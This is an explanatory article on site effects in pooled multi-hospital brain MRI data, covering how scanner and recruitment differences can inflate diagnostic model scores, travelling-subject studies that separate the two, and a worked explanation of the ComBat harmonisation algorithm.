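# Site effects in multi-centre neuroimaging and ComBat harmonisation as a check on multi-hospital evaluations of diagnostic AI

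## What are site effects, and how can they inflate a diagnostic model's score?

A site effect is a systematic difference between hospitals or research centres in the data they collect. In brain imaging, every scan from one centre may show a slightly thinner cortex than scans from another, or the values may vary more widely. Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Site effects how-to and when*, trace such differences to two kinds of cause. The technical causes are the scanner, its settings and the image-processing software. The human causes are that centres recruit from different populations and apply different criteria for who counts as ill or healthy. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (2019) calls the technical part measurement bias and the human part sampling bias. Only measurement bias is an error, because sampling bias reflects real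 differences between people, such as the thinner cortex a hospital should find if it scans older people.

"Site" here means a hospital or research centre together with its scanners, its scan settings and the people it recruits, since in practice these come together. Differences between sites can mislead a computer model that diagnoses illness from scans. The model learns from examples, and if most of the ill examples come from one hospital, anything peculiar to that hospital's scans helps to predict who is ill. The model can then score well in a study and fail in a clinic that supplied none of its examples.

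### From a scan to a table

Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a three-dimensional picture of the brain's anatomy, made up of small blocks, or voxels, each about a millimetre across. Most research on site effects uses measurements that software, usually FreeSurfer, extracts from the picture. *Multisite test–retest reliability and compatibility of brain metrics derived from FreeSurfer* (Haddad, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program processes a single image in more than thirty steps. FreeSurfer removes everything that is not brain, separates grey matter from white, and reconstructs the inner surface of the cortex, where it meets the white matter, and the outer surface. It then matches the folds of the brain to an atlas, which in the common version divides the cortex into 34 regions on each side. For each region, it gives the area, the volume and the thickness,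 which is the distance between the two surfaces.

Each of these numbers is a feature. A study's data form a table with one row per person and one column per feature, usually with many columns. *Explainable Deep Learning for Personalized Age Prediction With Brain Morphology* (2021) used 1,213 features and 387 people. *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2025), on autism, started with 1,417 features: nine measures for each of 68 cortical regions and seven for each of 115 other regions. With so many columns, small scanner differences in each can together clearly indicate which hospital a scan came from.

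Newer systems don't use the table. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) presents Neuro-VL, a model that learned from nearly one million routine examinations, reads complete scans and discusses them in ordinary language. But the statistical methods for site effects were developed for tabular data, and the problem is easiest to see there.

### Why researchers pool sites, and what differs between them

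One hospital rarely has enough patients, and pooling data from several makes small effects easier to detect. Bayer and colleagues add that small samples tend to give inflated accuracy estimates, that a finding from many places is more likely to hold elsewhere, and that some questions, such as how the brain changes over a lifetime, need a range of ages that no single study covers. However, more varied data also has larger site effects.

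Sites differ technically in the maker and model of the scanner, the strength of its magnet (commonly 1.5 or 3 tesla), the coils that receive the signal, and the timing of the radio pulses. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* (2026) compared two scanners of different makes and field strengths. Most whole-brain measures were similar, but the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, measured 13% larger at 3 tesla and the thalamus 6.6% smaller. According to the same article, small changes in pulse timing can shift measured cortical thickness by up to 0.3 mm, which is a lot for a sheet of tissue only a few millimetres thick.

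Software alone can change the measurements taken from a scan. When Haddad and colleagues ran the same scans through three versions of FreeSurfer, agreement on cortical thickness was worst along the cingulate gyrus, a fold on the brain's inner face, at 0.37 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. Newer versions can also affect a model's score. *Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI* (2026), which tested age prediction on scans from very weak magnets, found that switching from version 7.4.0 to 8.0.0 raised one model's R², a measure of fit, from −0.01 to 0.29.

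Sites also differ in the people they scan. ABIDE II is a public collection of scans from people with autism and healthy controls. *A linked independent component analysis framework for characterizing site-effect patterns* (Xu, Xing and Guo, 2026) lists what each of its 18 sites contributed to a sample of 913 people. The average age is 8 at one site and 38 at another. New York University supplied 75 people with autism and 29 controls, scanned on a Siemens machine, while the Kennedy Krieger Institute supplied 32 people with autism and 133 controls, scanned on a Philips. The University of Leuven supplied seven people with autism and no controls, so its data alone cannot be used to distinguish the effects of autism from those of its scanner. Researchers use the term "overlap" for the degree to which each site contains comparable people, including both patients and controls.

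### Two hospitals

A model's target is what it is meant to predict, here the diagnosis. A covariate is a recorded variable, such as age or sex, that also affects the features and whose effect an analyst wants to keep when adjusting for site.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of people whom the model classifies correctly. Accuracy makes a model look better than it is when one class is much larger than the other, so many studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among patients and the accuracy among controls. With two classes, chance level is 0.5. A third score, the AUC (area under the curve), applies to models that give each person a number rather than a class. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher number than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half. Chance level is again 0.5.

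Now suppose that two hospitals pool their scans.

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 10 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 |

The rule "anyone from A is ill, anyone from B is healthy" correctly classifies the 90 patients at A and the 90 controls at B, which is 180 of the 200 people, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is also 90%, because the rule is right about 90 of the 100 patients and 90 of the 100 controls, and the AUC is 0.9. Neither measure reveals that the rule uses only the site.

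Within either hospital, the rule cannot distinguish patients from controls. It labels everyone at A ill, so it is right about all the patients and none of the controls, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. It labels everyone at B healthy, which also gives 0.5. Plain accuracy is still 90% at each hospital, but only because 90% of the people at A are ill and 90% of those at B are healthy. The rule cannot classify anyone at a third hospital, C, because it only covers people from A and B.

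A model can follow this rule without a column headed "hospital". Suppose that the settings at A make the cortex read 0.3 mm thinner than at B, that the illness has no effect on thickness, and that average thickness varies from person to person along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. A cut-off halfway between the two hospitals' averages then places about 93% of people in the right hospital. Calling everyone below the cut-off ill gives the right diagnosis for about 85%, using thickness alone. The result would look plausible to a clinician, because many brain diseases thin the cortex. At C, the model calls nearly everyone ill if the scanner reads thin, and nearly everyone healthy if it reads thick. Balanced accuracy stays around 0.5 in both cases.

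Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the target in the study data but is not a sign of the illness. The example uses measurement bias, but sampling bias can have the same effect. If the people at A were older than those at B, a model could use signs of age in the same way.

### Why an ordinary test can miss it

Researchers train a model on one group of people, the training set, and score it on a different group, the test set. Whether site effects inflate the score depends on how the researchers divide the data between the two sets.

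In a mixed-site split, every site appears in both the training and test sets. If a fifth of each group in the example is held back, the test set contains 18 patients and 2 controls from A, and 2 patients and 18 controls from B. The hospital rule classifies 36 of these 40 people correctly, which is again 90%. It still works on people the model has never seen because they come from the same hospitals as the training set. In a held-out-site split, the test set consists of whole sites absent from training. A model trained only on A can't learn to use differences between the hospitals. If it finds no real sign of illness, it does best in training by calling everyone ill. At B, it then classifies only one person in ten correctly, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

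Splitting the data at random and leaving out whole sites can give different results on real data. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) examined how IQ relates to head movement in the scanner. Random splits of the pooled data gave a positive fit and revealed no problem, but leaving out whole sites helped to show that the pooled estimate depended on differences between sites.

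A site shortcut is different from leakage, which is the use of information from the test set in building or applying the model. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (2026) contains a clear case of leakage. Its first test allowed photographs of the same patient's eyes into both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept each patient's photographs in one set, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.62, while the AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. In the mixed-site split above, the score is misleading even though no information passes from the test set to the model.

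Correcting for site can itself introduce leakage. Harmonisation adjusts data from several sites to reduce the measurement differences between them, and the adjustment must be estimated from a set of scans. PennLINC's *Harmonization*, a guide from a neuroimaging group at the University of Pennsylvania, tells users to estimate it from the training set only.

### From the example to real data

Few collections are as lopsided as hospitals A and B, but the counts that Xu and colleagues give for ABIDE II allow a rough comparison. At its two largest sites, New York University and Kennedy Krieger, labelling everyone from New York as autistic and everyone from Kennedy Krieger as a control is right for 208 of 269 people, or 77%, against 60% for calling everyone a control. Across all 18 sites, guessing each site's more common diagnosis is right for 63%, against 56% for calling everyone a control. That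 seven-point advantage is small, but published improvements are often no larger.

An early warning came from the ADHD-200 Global Competition of 2011, in which 21 teams tried to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), in *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, report that their entry reached the highest accuracy, 62.5% on a three-way diagnosis, using only site, age, sex, handedness and IQ, without the scans. In the training data that passed quality checks, two sites had supplied about a quarter of the controls and no patients. Sex and IQ also differed between the groups, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the score came from site.

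An experiment can isolate that share by setting the correlation between device and illness in advance. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, did this with photoacoustic imaging, which combines laser pulses and ultrasound, in patients with narrowed leg arteries. The devices were the same make and model, yet a classifier could identify them perfectly, even after correction of the images for known faults. The researchers then trained diagnostic models on data in which the correlation between device and illness ranged from none to complete (it is 0.8 in the two-hospital example). A model trained at a correlation of 0.5 did well only when the test data had the same correlation, and it got worse as that correlation weakened or reversed. With complete correlation in the training data, predictions depended on the device alone.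 Models trained on uncorrelated data performed steadily throughout. The datasets were small and the images were not MRI, but the mechanism is the same as in the two-hospital example.

### The claim, and a proposed check

A model validated on pooled data from several hospitals may not work at a new clinic. *Toward universal representations of the living* (2026) notes that medical models often perform worse when moved to another hospital, and cites pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays that had relied on marks left by the device or the local protocol.

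In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, warns that a model can learn the peculiarities of a scanner or clinical site, for instance when all the diseased cases come from one instrument. Such a confounder is particularly hard to spot if the validation data share it, so the FDA advises that test data should generally come from sites not used in development. The agency has made the final version of the guidance a priority for its 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

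Testing a model at new sites takes time and money, however, and success at one site doesn't guarantee success at the next. A check that worked on existing data would therefore be useful, and the leading candidate is ComBat, a harmonisation method from genomics. ComBat corrects each feature's mean and spread at each site while preserving the effects of chosen covariates. The argument is that if a model's score stays high after this correction, it did not come from differences between scanners.

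## How much of the difference between hospitals' scans comes from the scanner, and how much from the patients?

ComBat works as a check only if it removes the differences between hospitals' scans that come from the scanners and keeps those that come from the patients. The two are mixed together in pooled data. A classifier can easily learn which hospital made a scan, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it relied on scanner differences or patient differences. To separate them, researchers have to scan the same people on every scanner.

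### Recognising a hospital from its scans

A site probe is a classifier that predicts the site instead of the diagnosis. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) built one using 1,880 structural scans from 41 sites. Nearly half the people scanned had Parkinson's disease. They trained a neural network on 80% of each site's scans, and it correctly identified the site for 85% of the rest. They then tried to remove the scanner's effect by matching the brightness of every scan to a reference image, but accuracy stayed at 85%. Next they replaced the brightness data with a map of how much each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard atlas, which leaves only shape. Accuracy fell to 54%, still far above chance.

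When the scans were randomly assigned to ten made-up sites, the network identified the site about 10% of the time, which is chance. The real sites therefore differ systematically, but this doesn't show whether the people or the machines are responsible. Brain shape varies with age and illness, so a shape map partly reflects whom a site recruited. It also reflects distortion from the scanner and errors in the software that fits a brain to the atlas. In a statistical test, disease status and scanner type contributed to the network's success with all three kinds of image, and age also contributed when the network had only shape.

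Souza and colleagues had trained their network for this very task. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, showed that the task does not require a trained network at all. The study concerned foundation models, which are large networks that learn from many scans and that other researchers then reuse for their own purposes. Rahbar took three networks of the same design. One had learned from about 41,000 brain scans, one from CT scans, and one had random weights and had learned nothing. Rahbar left each network unchanged and fitted a simple linear classifier to its output, using 546 people from six sites of ABIDE I, the predecessor of the autism collection ABIDE II. The score is balanced accuracy corrected for chance. With *K* sites,

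score = (balanced accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*),

so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. For six sites, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 96%.

| What the classifier received | Site score, ABIDE I | Site score, six sites of ABIDE II |
|---|---|---|
| Output of network trained on brain scans | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Output of network trained on CT scans | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Output of untrained network | 0.96 | 0.88 |
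| Image shrunk to 12×12×12 voxels, no network | 0.95 | not tested |

Untrained networks of two other designs scored 0.92 and 0.99 on ABIDE I, and sharper images made no difference. The shrunken image contains only 1,728 numbers, each covering a block about 14 mm wide, several times the thickness of the cortex. It was nearly useless for predicting age (R² of 0.07) and weak for sex (0.33), yet it identified the site about as well as any network did. Rahbar had not removed the skull or aligned the heads, so the position of the head in the image may have helped. Head position can't fully explain the result, because Souza and colleagues had done both and could still recognise the site.

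Rahbar's scores for age, sex and diagnosis were all far below those for site. The highest, at any depth of any network, was 0.41 on ABIDE I. Training did not reliably improve these predictions either. A trained network scored at least 0.05 higher than the untrained one in one of 30 comparisons and at least 0.05 lower in nine. On functional scans of 534 people from the same collection, the site score was lower, at 0.81, but still above the scores for age (R² of 0.51), diagnosis (0.29) and sex (0.14). Cleaner training would not solve the problem, because the site signal is in the scans before any network processes them.

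To test whether differences between people explain the site signal, Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' outputs and repeated the probe. The scores kept between 95% and 99.8% of their value, so these three variables explain very little of the signal. But they don't describe people completely. Patients at one hospital may move more in the scanner, for example, and ABIDE has no record of the same person scanned at two sites, which could show whether the signal comes from the scanner or the patients.

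### What else goes when the site signal goes

Rahbar used iterative null-space projection to test whether the site signal is separate enough from the anatomy to be removed without losing anything else. This method trains a linear classifier to recognise the site, deletes the directions the classifier relied on from the network's output, and repeats until a classifier can detect little site signal. At the network's last stage, this lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07. ComBat, applied to the same output, lowered it to zero.

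Removing site effects made little difference on a task with one answer per person. Balanced accuracy in predicting sex at held-out sites rose from 0.58 to 0.63 with projection and to 0.62 with ComBat, but neither gain was significant.

The result was very different for segmentation, in which a model labels each voxel with the brain structure it belongs to. Segmentation is usually scored by Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and reference labels, with 1 being perfect. Rahbar attached a segmentation module to the network, trained it on two sites, and got a Dice of 0.84 on held-out sites. Deleting the site directions at all five stages of the network cut this to 0.18. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83, so the loss came from removing those particular directions, not just from having fewer directions. Dice fell from 0.83 to 0.004 for the hippocampus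 and from 0.83 to 0.65 for the cerebral cortex.

In this network, then, the directions that carry site information also carry anatomy. Rahbar trained the module before the deletion, and one trained afterwards might recover some of the lost performance. Without the deletion, the module worked well at hospitals outside its training data, even though site information was present throughout the network. A probe that successfully identifies the site therefore does not prove that a model's answers depend on site.

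### Why pooled data cannot separate the two causes

Suppose that controls at hospital A have an average cortical thickness of 2.40 mm and controls at hospital B 2.50 mm. The scanner at A may read 0.10 mm low, A's volunteers may really have a thinner cortex, or both may contribute in any proportion. Scanning another thousand people at each hospital would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from the scanner and how much from the volunteers. Adjusting for age and sex removes only the differences that age and sex explain. Xu and colleagues had no repeat scans of the same people in their analysis of ABIDE II, and they acknowledge that they could not fully separate measurement bias from sampling bias.

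Researchers can separate the scanner's effect from that of recruitment by scanning a few volunteers, called travelling subjects, at both hospitals. Their brains hardly change between visits, so if they average 2.43 mm at A and 2.50 mm at B, the scanner accounts for 0.07 mm of the gap and recruitment for the remaining 0.03 mm.

In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, a Japanese team did this calculation for resting-state functional MRI, which records slow changes in blood oxygen while a person lies still. The features are connections: for each pair of brain regions, a number for how closely their signals rise and fall together. With 268 regions there are 35,778 pairs. The team had a pooled collection of 805 patients and controls from nine sites, in which more than 30% of the connections differed significantly between sites. They also sent nine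 healthy men, aged 24 to 32, to 12 sites, including those nine. For each connection they fitted two equations at once:

pooled data: connectivity = const + *m*(site) + *s*(site, group) + *d*(diagnosis) + *e*

travelling subjects: connectivity = const + *m*(site) + *p*(person) + *e*

| Term | Meaning | Values estimated for each connection |
|---|---|---|
| const | average connectivity | 1 |
| *m* | measurement bias | 12, one per site |
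| *s* | sampling bias, separate for each group | 6 for controls, 3 for depression, 3 for schizophrenia |
| *d* | disorder: how patients differ from controls | 3, for depression, schizophrenia and autism |
| *p* | participant: how a traveller differs from the average traveller | 9 |
| *e* | noise | none |

The first equation gives the same predictions if any amount is added to *m* at a site and subtracted from *s* for every group there, so pooling more data cannot separate the two. The second equation has no *s*, because the same nine men were scanned at every site, so it determines the differences in *m* between sites. Substituting those values into the first equation leaves *s* as the remainder. The team also required *m*, *p* and each set of *s* to average zero, so that each bias is a departure from the typical site.

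The combined equations still did not have a single solution, so the team added a penalty on large values to obtain one. Without the penalty, the estimates of *m* and *s* for controls tended to move in opposite directions, even in shuffled data where site had no real effect. The team set the strength of the penalty to minimise these false correlations. The equations also assume that a scanner shifts everyone's measurements by the same amount, and scans of nine healthy young men are a narrow basis for applying that assumption to older patients.

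### How large the two biases are

The team compared the terms by taking the standard deviation of each across all the connections. A larger standard deviation means the term shifts more connections by larger amounts.

| Term | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
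| Sampling bias, controls | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, depression | 0.021 |

Measurement bias was thus 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as the effect of an illness, and sampling bias about 0.6 to 0.9 times as large. (The autism figure includes some sampling bias, because all the patients with autism came from one site.) The variances of independent effects add up, so squaring the standard deviations gives a rough estimate of each share. By this estimate, the scanner accounts for about 70% of the site effect among controls and nearly 80% among patients.

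Which connections the scanner affects matters as well as the size of the effect. If the scanner and the illness changed different connections, a model could learn to ignore the ones changed by the scanner. The team found that the two patterns were somewhat similar. Their correlation averaged 0.13 and was highest, at 0.31, between depression and the measurement bias of one Tokyo site. A model trained to detect depression in these data could therefore accidentally pick up some of a scanner's effects.

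The largest source of measurement bias was a scanner setting, the direction in which the scanner encodes position as it builds up each slice. The next largest were the manufacturer, the receiving coil and the scanner model, in that order. The sites had tried to use the same protocol, but the limits of their machines and their local habits led to differences.

Scanning more people at each site may not eliminate sampling bias. If all sites drew at random from one population, the variance of the bias at a site would be ξ²/*N*, where ξ² is the variance between people and *N* the number scanned, and it would shrink towards zero as *N* grew. If each site draws from its own subpopulation, the variance is ξ²/*N* + σ², where σ² is the variance between subpopulations and stays the same however many people the site scans. The second formula fitted the controls better, but the evidence is thin because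 there were only six sites. If it is right, ten hospitals with a hundred patients each represent an illness better than one hospital with a thousand.

Yamashita, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) made the comparison again in *Computational mechanisms of neuroimaging biomarkers*, with 84 travelling subjects and 29 sites, but did not estimate sampling bias. In the newer of their two sets of travellers, the median effect on a connection was 0.026 for the scanner and 0.016 for the protocol, compared with 0.019 for depression, 0.020 for autism and 0.029 for schizophrenia. The scanner again mattered about as much as the illness. Both effects were small compared with the differences between people (0.107) and between repeated scans of one person (0.138). Diagnosis may still be possible, because a model can combine many connections. The team's classifiers, which select and average connections, improved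 the ratio of illness-related to person-related variation almost fifteenfold.

### Structural scans

Functional scans vary more between scanners than ordinary structural scans do. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, attributes this partly to fast imaging sequences that are sensitive to unevenness in the magnetic field. In *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 people on six machines each and found that, for some groups of features, the variation between machines was as large as the variation between people, or larger. This effect was less pronounced in ordinary structural scans than in functional ones.

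Scanner effects are less pronounced in structural scans, but they are still present. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) scanned the same 14 adults on four machines, all from one manufacturer and all at 3 tesla. The volumes of 40 out of 82 brain regions still differed significantly between machines. In a separate group of 294 children, some with ADHD, the average measurement bias, which comes from the scanner, was 0.056 on a standardised scale. The sampling bias, which comes from recruitment, was 0.038 in healthy children and 0.040 in those with ADHD. Measurement bias was again about one and a half times sampling bias, close to the ratio for controls in the functional data. Subtracting the scanner effect estimated from the 14 adults lowered the measurement bias to 0.048 and barely changed the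 sampling bias, whereas ComBat lowered both.

Whether biases of this size matter depends on the size of the effect being studied. *Lifespan Volume Trajectories From Non–harmonized T1–Weighted MRI Do Not Differ* (2022) reports that the measured brain volumes of 23 adults differed by only 1 to 5% across three 3-tesla scanners. Correcting for those differences did not significantly change the curves of volume against age in 856 people aged 5 to 91. Ageing changes the brain so much over a lifetime that a difference of a few per cent hardly shows. Psychiatric disorders have subtler effects, and a diagnostic model has to detect them in individual patients.

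### One brain on 116 scanners

The studies so far cover at most a few dozen machines. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (Hays, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) covers many more. It tests HACA3+, a neural network that harmonises whole images instead of tables of features. The network encodes a scan's anatomy separately from its contrast and its faults, then redraws the anatomy with the contrast of a chosen target scan. The researchers trained it on scans of 996 people from 132 scanners at 64 sites. They validated it on three sets of travelling subjects: 14 people who each visited a few of nine sites, five people at three institutions, and one healthy man scanned on 116 scanners.

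That man's scans show measurement bias unusually directly, because a sample of one person rules out sampling bias. Across scanners, the standard deviations of the measured volumes of nine brain regions were 3.9 to 9.0% of their means before harmonisation and 1.5 to 2.9% after it. Cerebral white matter had the largest relative drop, from 6.2 to 1.5%. The overlap of each region with its outline in the first scan also improved significantly in eight of the nine regions. Variation fell for the five travellers too, but there were too few of them for a significant result.

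Despite its larger training set, HACA3+ did not do significantly better with complete images on any of the three sets than HACA3, an earlier version of the network trained on only 21 scanners. It did consistently better on the scans of Warrington and colleagues, which neither version had seen in training, and Hays and colleagues attribute this mainly to the additional data.

Scans of a single traveller can't show whether harmonisation keeps the differences between people. A program that made every brain look the same would remove all the variation between his scans, but it would be useless. A study needs many travellers to show that those differences survive, and some of them must be patients if it is also to show that signs of illness do. Nine of the 14 people in the first set had multiple sclerosis, but the researchers measured how closely the harmonised images resembled the target scans,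 not whether a model could still diagnose the disease.

### The cost, and the next upgrade

Using travelling subjects takes a lot of work because every traveller has to visit every hospital, so the number of visits is the number of travellers multiplied by the number of hospitals. The Japanese team's nine men needed 143 scanning sessions, each with up to three ten-minute functional recordings, according to *A multi-site, multi-disorder resting-state magnetic resonance image database*. Warrington and colleagues needed 165 sessions for 20 people. Scanning the first ten people took just over two years, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and scanning the other ten took six months. Most travellers are healthy adults, who can give up the time and tolerate repeated scans more easily than patients can.

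Scanners can also change during a study. In that study, one Philips scanner received a software upgrade after scanning six of the 20 people, another ran three versions of its software, and two of the original six scanners were replaced between the halves of the project. An estimate of measurement bias applies to one scanner with one set of settings and one software version. After an upgrade the old estimate may be wrong, and only scans of the same people before and after the upgrade can show by how much. A clinic has no estimate if none of the travellers were scanned there.

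## How does ComBat adjust for site?

Most studies have no travelling subjects, so researchers have to estimate each site's effect from the pooled data alone. ComBat compares the sites after allowing for recorded differences between their people, such as age and sex, and treats any remaining gap as a site effect. It removes this gap whether it comes from the scanner or from unrecorded differences between the hospitals' patients. This would explain why ComBat lowered sampling bias as well as measurement bias in the study by Shou and colleagues.

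### From gene chips to brain scans

Johnson, Rabinovic and Li (2007), in *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, designed ComBat for microarrays, chips that measure the activity of many genes at once. Laboratories process these chips in batches, which can differ from one another for non-biological reasons. Existing corrections often needed more than 25 samples per batch, but most studies used far smaller batches. ComBat therefore estimates a batch's effect on one gene partly from its effects on all the other genes. It was robust to outliers in small batches and performed about as well as existing methods in large ones.

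Pooled brain scans pose the same problem, with sites in place of batches and features in place of genes. Fortin and colleagues (2017) first applied ComBat to diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue and is mostly used to study the brain's white matter. They used scans of 205 healthy people from two scanners. The measurements depended heavily on the scanner, and they showed that pooling them uncorrected could do more harm than good. ComBat removed the scanner differences better than the other corrections they compared, and it kept the effects of age. One of the others, global scaling, applies a single shift and a single scale to all of a site's measurements, so it can't correct for scanner effects that vary across the brain.

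The team extended the work to cortical thickness in 2018. Bayer and colleagues report that after ComBat, a classifier could no longer identify the site, and age predictions from the scans became neither better nor worse. ComBat has since become the standard method for measurements taken from MRI. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, counted more than 8,000 citations by March 2025.

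### The model

ComBat describes each measurement as a sum:

*y* = α + *x*β + γ + δε

The example below uses the thickness of one cortical region in one 60-year-old, with age as the only covariate. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *y* | the measurement | 2.55 mm |
| α | the average over all sites, here for a person of 50 | 2.50 mm |
| *x*β | the effect of the covariates, here years over 50 times −0.004 mm | −0.04 mm |
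| γ | the site's shift, which raises or lowers everyone's value there | to be estimated |
| δ | the site's scale, which widens or narrows the spread of values there | to be estimated |
| ε | the person's own deviation, including noise, with standard deviation σ | σ = 0.10 mm |

Every feature has its own α, β and σ, and every combination of site and feature has its own γ and δ, so the number of site effects grows quickly. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* (Chen, Beer and colleagues, 2021) used 62 thickness measurements from 64 sites, which gives 3,968 shifts (γ) and as many scales (δ), but had only 505 people, or about eight per site. An average of eight values is a poor estimate of a scanner's effect, and the method of Johnson and colleagues was meant to solve this problem.

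### The algorithm

1. Regress. For each feature, fit a linear regression to all the scans, with the covariates and the site as predictors. This gives α and β, and the spread left over gives σ.
2. Standardise. Subtract the average and the covariate effects from each measurement and divide by σ, so that *z* = (*y* − α − *x*β)/σ. The site's effect is still in *z*, because this step doesn't subtract it.
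3. Estimate each site's shift and scale. The raw shift, γ̂, is the average of *z* at the site, and the raw scale is the standard deviation of *z* there. Both are now in units of σ, so a shift of 0.5 means 0.05 mm in the example.
4. Shrink the estimates. Pull each feature's shift and scale towards values typical of all features at the same site, and pull harder when the site has few scans.
5. Adjust. Subtract the shrunken shift from *z* and divide by the shrunken scale.
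6. Add the covariate effects back. Multiply by σ, then add α + *x*β.

The fourth step is called empirical Bayes. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst combines data with a prior, which is a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. The method is "empirical" because the prior comes from the data too. For the shift, the formula is

γ* = (*n*τ²γ̂ + δ²γ̄) / (*n*τ² + δ²)

Here *n* is the number of scans from the site, and δ² is the variance of the feature's standardised values there. The prior's mean, γ̄, and variance, τ², are the mean and variance of the site's raw shifts over all features.

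Suppose that the scanner seems to read this region half a standard deviation too thick, so γ̂ = 0.5. Over all regions the site's shifts average zero (γ̄ = 0) with a variance of τ² = 0.04, and δ² = 1.44. With 20 scans from the site,

γ* = (20 × 0.04 × 0.5 + 1.44 × 0) / (20 × 0.04 + 1.44) = 0.4 / 2.24 = 0.18

and with 200 scans,

γ* = (200 × 0.04 × 0.5 + 1.44 × 0) / (200 × 0.04 + 1.44) = 4 / 9.44 = 0.42

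The caution is reasonable because an average of 20 scans has a standard error of 1.2/√20, or 0.27, so a good part of the 0.5 could be chance. A real shift of that size would also be unusual for this scanner, since its shifts in other regions are typically around 0.2, the square root of τ². With 200 scans, the standard error falls to 0.08 and the site's own data for the region should count for more. Those data and the information from other regions count equally when *n* = δ²/τ², which here is 36 scans.

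Shrinkage makes ComBat correct too little if the scanner really does measure the region as half a standard deviation too thick. With 20 scans, ComBat leaves 0.32 of the shift in the data, compared with 0.08 with 200 scans. A small hospital can therefore remain recognisable in a feature where its scanner is unusual.

The scale has a similar formula:

δ²* = (θ + ½Σ(*z* − γ*)²) / (*n*/2 + λ − 1)

The sum runs over the site's scans, and θ and λ describe how the variances at that site are distributed across features. The formula can be rearranged as a weighted average of the feature's own variance and the typical variance at the site. The typical variance, which acts as the prior, counts as 2(*m*²/*s*² + 1) extra scans, where *m* is the mean of the variances and *s* their standard deviation. If the variances average 1.44 and have a standard deviation of 0.24, the prior counts as 74 scans. This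 is consistent with Jodoin and colleagues' warning that a poor prior can distort the scale even at sites with more than about 100 people. Each of the two formulas needs the other's result, so the program alternates between them until the values settle.

For a person of 60, the model predicts 2.50 − 0.04 = 2.46 mm. The scan's measured value is 2.55 mm, so *z* = 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. This example uses a shrunken scale of 1.2, the square root of 1.44.

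| | Site with 20 scans | Site with 200 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the shift | 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72 | 0.9 − 0.42 = 0.48 |
| Divide by the scale | 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.60 | 0.48 / 1.2 = 0.40 |
| Multiply by σ | 0.06 mm | 0.04 mm |
| Add 2.46 mm | 2.52 mm | 2.50 mm |

The same scan therefore gets a different adjusted thickness depending on how many other people the hospital scanned. In both cases the thickness still reflects the person's age of 60, because the last step adds the effect of age back, so analysts comparing groups of different ages still need to adjust for age afterwards. Diagnosis can also be a covariate, which preserves its effect but causes problems when the aim is to predict diagnosis.

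### What must hold for the correction to work

The model's simplicity depends on several assumptions, and researchers have produced a variant of ComBat for most of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Variant that relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates have straight-line effects | Brain volume rises in childhood and falls in old age | ComBat-GAM |
| Sites differ only in each feature's mean and spread | Two regions are more closely correlated at one site | CovBat |
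| Each scan comes from a different person | Patients return for a second scan | Longitudinal ComBat |
| A feature's position in the brain is irrelevant | A scanner distorts a patch of neighbouring voxels | Tensor-ComBat |
| Covariates don't affect the spread | Thickness varies more among the old | ComBatLS |
| The analyst knows which scans belong together | Nobody recorded a change of settings | ComBat-GMM |
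| Covariates have the same effect at every site | A scanner exaggerates all differences by 10% | none of these |

ComBat-GAM replaces the straight line *x*β with a smooth curve. It joins short pieces of curve and penalises "wiggliness" so that the result doesn't follow every bump in the data. A study of the whole lifespan needs a curve like this because a straight line would give the wrong normal values for children, and a children's hospital would then appear to have a faulty scanner. Bayer and colleagues caution that a flexible curve can fit one dataset too closely and transfer badly to new people.

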